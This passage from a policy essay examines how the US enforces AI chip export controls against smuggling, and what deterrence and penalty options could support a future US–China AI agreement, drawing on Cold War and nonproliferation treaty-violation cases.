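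Policy changes weaken the penalties further, because a smuggler who expects the goods to become legal has less reason to fear a lasting penalty. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Hao Global pleas, President Trump said the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the two chips Hsu had admitted smuggling. As of December 2026, the government still permitted these sales case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there.

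Honest buyers have also faced delays. In August 2025, an official told Reuters that the backlog of export license applications was the longest in more than 30 years. Such delays make compliance less rewarding, as false accusations do in Avenhaus's model. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) tried to add a reward by raising the possibility, in its preamble, of larger shipments and less paperwork for countries whose chips the government could verify.

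### How likely is exposure?

Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because investigators can count only the schemes they have found. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling goes undetected.

The share of smuggled chips that is eventually discovered matters for deterrence as well as for estimating how many chips are smuggled. If half are discovered, a smuggler faces roughly a 50 percent chance of exposure, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain should be enough to deter. If only 10 percent are discovered, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. Nobody can say whether current penalties are adequate, because nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

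Nvidia's assurances about smuggling have also been unreliable. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that smuggling does happen (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

### What each kind of cheat stands to lose

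Suppose a smuggler buys 2,400 chips at $30,000 each, as in the Malaysian case, and sells them for 50 percent more. The smuggler spends $72 million and makes a profit of $36 million, and the largest civil fine is $144 million. The 50 percent markup is an assumption, as is the size of the cloud company in the table, which owns 50,000 chips and rents them out at $2 an hour.

| | Gain | Possible loss | Detection probability needed to deter |
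|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller with assets in the US | $36 million | Fine of $144 million, and prison | Below 20% |
| Reseller behind a foreign shell company | $36 million | A few thousand dollars | Nearly 100% |
| Foreign cloud company | $36 million | The same fine, and $438 million if a cutoff from new chips costs it half a year's rental income | About 6% |
| State-backed buyer in China | Computing power it cannot buy legally | The price of any shipment the authorities seize | Probably no achievable level |

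The cloud company is the easiest to deter because it has a business to protect and needs a steady supply of new chips. Pings and audits should work well on such companies, but they can serve the same customers more safely by renting out chips over the internet. Renting 2,400 chips to a Chinese firm would bring in $42 million a year, and every chip would stay at its approved address. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) treats remote access as an easier way around the controls than smuggling. Another of the three bills attached to the defense bill targets remote access, but enforcing it would require records of customers and their work, which location checks do not provide.

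A reseller's legal risk depends on whether prosecutors can reach the person responsible. Someone in Texas faces severe penalties, while the anonymous owner of a dissolved company in a country that will not extradite faces almost none. Exporters could give the overseas reseller more to lose by requiring a deposit, refundable only if the chips keep checking in. A deposit of $15,000 per chip would equal the smuggler's whole profit, and a 50 percent chance of losing it would remove the incentive to smuggle.

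The state-backed buyer is the one most like the operator in an AI treaty. US courts cannot imprison its managers, and the Entity List threatens to deny it goods that the defense bill would deny it anyway. Refusing every license strengthens the ban but leaves the US with no licenses to threaten to withhold. For this buyer, enforcement raises the cost of chips, as a tax would. If the authorities seize one shipment in ten, each chip that arrives costs 11 percent more, and if they seize half, it costs twice as much. Feldgoise expects the extra costs to deter some smuggling but says the exact amount is unknowable. A state-backed buyer will probably pay them if it thinks AI may decide the balance of power.

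### Chips already in China

US inspectors can examine chips in China only if the Chinese government agrees, and it has no reason to let them look for smuggled goods. The Act's mechanisms also would not apply to chips that entered China before the rules took effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these chips already had the computing power of 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Their owners can disconnect them from the internet, alter their firmware and open them without the US government finding out.

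*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were also in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. The chips were waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, so they were held up by China's import policy rather than US enforcement.

Feldgoise says enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. That aim is realistic, and it is valuable in a market that buys new chips every year. It would not be enough for a treaty in which one undetected shipment could supply a prohibited training run. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. Like the usage licenses described earlier, this could make newly smuggled chips much less useful, but smuggled chips already in China would keep running.

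## What followed when treaty violations were detected

US courts can imprison a smuggler in Texas, but a government that catches another government breaking an agreement has to decide for itself how to respond. Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, examined that decision in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and argued mostly about how to detect violations. Iklé pointed out that detection alone does not deter violations. A government holds back only if it expects the response to hurt it more than the violation helps it, and it may expect to discourage that response, get around it or put up with it. If it does, the loss L in the inspection game is close to zero, and no detection probability is high enough to deter it.

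### Why governments may not respond

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé's RAND memorandum on the same question, considers four consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé had little faith in world opinion. The evidence is often technical or comes from secret sources, the violator denies it, and uninvolved countries would rather not take sides. In the injured country, the leaders who signed the agreement have to admit that it failed and ask voters to pay for more weapons. A violation can even be followed by concessions. In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force and was reintroducing conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Three months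 later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's.

Threatening only to restore the earlier situation is weak because the violator would end up no worse off than if the agreement had never existed, and would keep whatever it gained from cheating. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to show in advance that it would go beyond restoration, even if that meant higher defense spending and a faster arms race. The violator has to believe that the injured country will accept those consequences.

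Much of the work on verifying AI agreements does not cover what happens after a violation is detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, explicitly leaves enforcement out of its scope. Evidence about responses to violations therefore has to come from older treaties.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outward. In July 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction in central Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, facing across thousands of kilometers of Soviet land. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

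In October 1983, President Reagan received *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (Clark, 1983), a memo from his national security adviser whose full title ended "So What?". Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations in January 1984. In November 1986, the United States exceeded the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty that both sides had been observing, and gave Soviet violations as a reason. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written while the radar still stood, cited the long American debate as evidence that detecting a violation does not guarantee a swift response.

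The pressure eventually worked. In 1988 the United States said it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar existed. In October 1989, more than six years after the satellites found it, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the existing treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

Several things made this violation unusually easy to reverse. The radar was unfinished, so the United States had time to wait and the Soviet Union gave up nothing it was using. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had inherited the project and wanted the new treaty more than the radar. Satellite images could also show that the building had been torn down, whereas nobody can confirm that an operator has deleted every copy of a trained model.

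### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Within months, the agency found from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA publicly demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

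In 1994 the United States considered imposing sanctions on North Korea or attacking its reactor. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 US troops in its first 90 days. The United States instead offered two modern reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year if North Korea froze its plutonium program. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen reactor for eight years.

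The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the treaty, arguing that only one day remained in the notice period from its earlier withdrawal announcement. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions that month, 14 years after the first evidence of a violation.

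*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the think tank NIPP, compares the North Korean and Krasnoyarsk cases with those of Versailles and Iraq. It also examines whether inducements combined with penalties worked better than either alone. In North Korea, the inducements secured eight years without new plutonium, which no penalty achieved before or afterward, but they did not end the program.

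### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, but its board did not formally find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. The first UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

Sanctions became much heavier over the next six years, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019.

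On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in noncompliance. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. They could act this quickly only because both had spent years preparing. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country in early July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 they still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. The bombing had damaged the plants, but it had also left the agency unable to verify the location of about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, more than ten significant quantities. Nor did it settle the dispute. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on a summit in September 2026, mentions a "stalled war in Iran".

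### Russia's missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By late 2011, US officials reportedly suspected that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, broke the treaty. The US later said that Russia had tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and to short range from a mobile launcher, so the violation was clear only when both kinds of test were considered together.

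The United States privately raised Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. It imposed trade restrictions on two Russian manufacturers in December 2017, by which time Russia had deployed the prohibited missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own missile 16 days later. Russia denied the violation throughout and kept its missile.

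Baker judges that the strongest verification system for US–Russian treaties has had no known major failures, because it detected the few known attempts at serious violations, including the development of a banned type of missile. By that standard, verification of the INF Treaty succeeded. But the treaty collapsed, and the American response was mostly the kind of restoration that Iklé thought too weak to deter violations.

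### Months of warning, years of delay

| Case | First evidence | Public accusation | First substantial penalty | Delay from evidence to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 | November 1986, US exceeds SALT II limits | 3 years 4 months |
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | February 1993 | November 2002, fuel oil stopped | About 10 years |
| Iran | August 2002 | June 2003 | December 2006, UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months |
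| Russian missile | Late 2011 | July 2014 | December 2017, trade restrictions | About 6 years |

(The fuel oil penalty in North Korea punished the uranium program, so the plutonium violation of 1992 arguably never received a penalty of its own.)

In the earlier example, an operator with 50,000 altered chips needed 58 days for a prohibited training run. The fastest accusation in the table took six months, long enough for three such runs, and the fastest penalty took long enough for 20.

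These cases leave out states that complied for fear of the consequences, so they are not a fair sample. Governments also had less reason to hurry when a weapon took years to build, and they can act much faster. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on the 14th, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on the 22nd, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on the 28th. Two weeks would be soon enough to interrupt many training runs. But the photographs were easy to understand, the missiles threatened American cities, and the US Navy was already nearby, while a few altered chips in a laboratory would be a much less obvious reason to risk a war.

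### What could follow a finding of altered chips

The responses below assume an agreement between the United States and China. The speeds are rough judgments based on the cases above and recent trade disputes.

| Response | Who could impose it | How fast | Cost to the one imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | The inspectorate, if the agreement allows it | Days to weeks | Staff time |
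| Suspended chip supply | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan and other suppliers | Deliveries stop within days, but the effect builds over a year or more | Lost sales and retaliation |
| Sanctions | Any government | Days to announce, often years to work | Lost trade |
| Withdrawal from the limits | Either party | Days to months | The safety that the agreement provided |
| Sabotage | An intelligence agency | Hours if it has prepared access, possibly years if not | Exposure and retaliation in kind |
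| Force | A military | Hours to days | Possibly war between nuclear powers |

Extra inspections are cheap and can clear an honest operator, but a guilty one can refuse them, as North Korea did.

A government can suspend chip sales quickly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. The buyer feels the effect more slowly because its existing chips keep working. If computing power worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, an operator that had kept pace until its supply stopped would have 40 percent of its expected capacity after one year and 16 percent after two. The shortfall would be smaller if the operator could make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its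 own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to withhold chips that China is hardly buying would not deter it much.

China also needs a way to penalize the United States. It cannot cut off the supply of AI chips, because American companies do not buy them from China, but it can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in many high-performance magnets. After China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, a magnet shortage stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May.

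Sanctions against the United States or China would have to come from individual governments, since both countries have a veto in the Security Council. The two traded about $580 billion worth of goods in 2024, so broad sanctions would be very expensive for whoever imposed them.

A country can withdraw from a treaty without anyone else's consent, but the notice period can be longer than a training run. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. Withdrawal is the response most like Iklé's restoration, although in Gan's model the return to a dangerous race is also a penalty, if the injured country is willing to impose it.

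None of these responses can stop a run if the operator refuses to cooperate, but sabotage might. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Bombing a data center would stop the work there, but the operator could keep copies of the model elsewhere, and inspectors would probably lose access to the remaining chips, just as nuclear inspectors lost access to sites in Iran. Governments would therefore be most afraid to use the responses that are fast enough to interrupt a run. This makes expiring usage licenses more attractive, because they could stop the chips without an attack, unless the operator has defeated them too.

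### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments could shorten the delay by deciding on the penalty before anyone cheats. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a procedure called snapback. If a participant complained of significant violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and Iran's friends on the Council could not use a veto to stop them.

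Even an automatic penalty depends on some states to trigger it and others to enforce it. UN sanctions on Iran returned 30 days after Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, as the 2015 nuclear deal provided. But the three countries had waited six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits, and Russia and China refused to recognize the renewed sanctions.

Even a 30-day deadline may be too long for AI. Suppose inspectors discover the tampering on day 38 of the 76-day run, when a quarter of the computation is done. If the operator continues until the deadline, it will have finished 80 percent. With a 7-day deadline, it will have finished 35 percent.

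A shorter deadline leaves less time to find an innocent explanation, so a false alarm could trigger a penalty that nobody wanted. This risk depends heavily on how much evidence is needed to trigger the penalty. The next table uses the error rates from the earlier two-stage examination and assumes monthly visits to 50 data centers, with 300 chips sampled per visit.

| Confirmed altered chips needed in one visit | False triggers if every operator is honest | Chance of triggering per visit if an operator altered 1% of its chips |
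|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every three weeks | 93% |
| 2 | One every four years | 75% |
| 3 | Less than one every 300 years | 51% |

Requiring three chips nearly eliminates false triggers, and three monthly visits would still have an 88 percent chance of catching the dishonest operator. Even then, a faulty batch of seals could trigger penalties at many honest data centers in the same month.

The automatic part of the response should therefore be something governments can undo, such as a pause in chip deliveries during the investigation. If the chips turn out to be faulty, deliveries resume and the operator gets compensation. Sanctions, withdrawal and the use of force are much harder to reverse and should require a decision. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement built into the verification system, to prevent abuse. This would protect honest operators,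 but it would also let each party delay enforcement.

They also suggest imposing a penalty with some probability when the evidence is ambiguous. On average, a one-in-ten chance of the full penalty is as severe for an operator as a guaranteed penalty one-tenth the size. The smaller, guaranteed penalty seems safer for an agreement between rivals, because choosing at random would occasionally impose the full penalty on an honest state.

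Any advance commitment also has to survive changes of government. According to a 1985 book from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, technical problems stay solved, whereas détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal within three years of agreeing to it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their existing arrangement for economic and trade consultations.

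After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

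Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

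None of these announcements includes inspections, penalties, or a limit on training that an inspector could check. The channel could still be useful if the two countries later agree on limits. The first response Baker and colleagues list for an ambiguous finding is to ask for an explanation, which is faster if officials already know whom to call. During the Cold War, a permanent US–Soviet commission handled complaints of this kind, including the one about Krasnoyarsk, though it did not resolve that dispute by itself.

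The United States is using chip controls for other purposes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The United States therefore has fewer new restrictions to threaten if China breaks a future agreement, but it can offer to lift more of them in return for inspections, if China still wants the chips by then.
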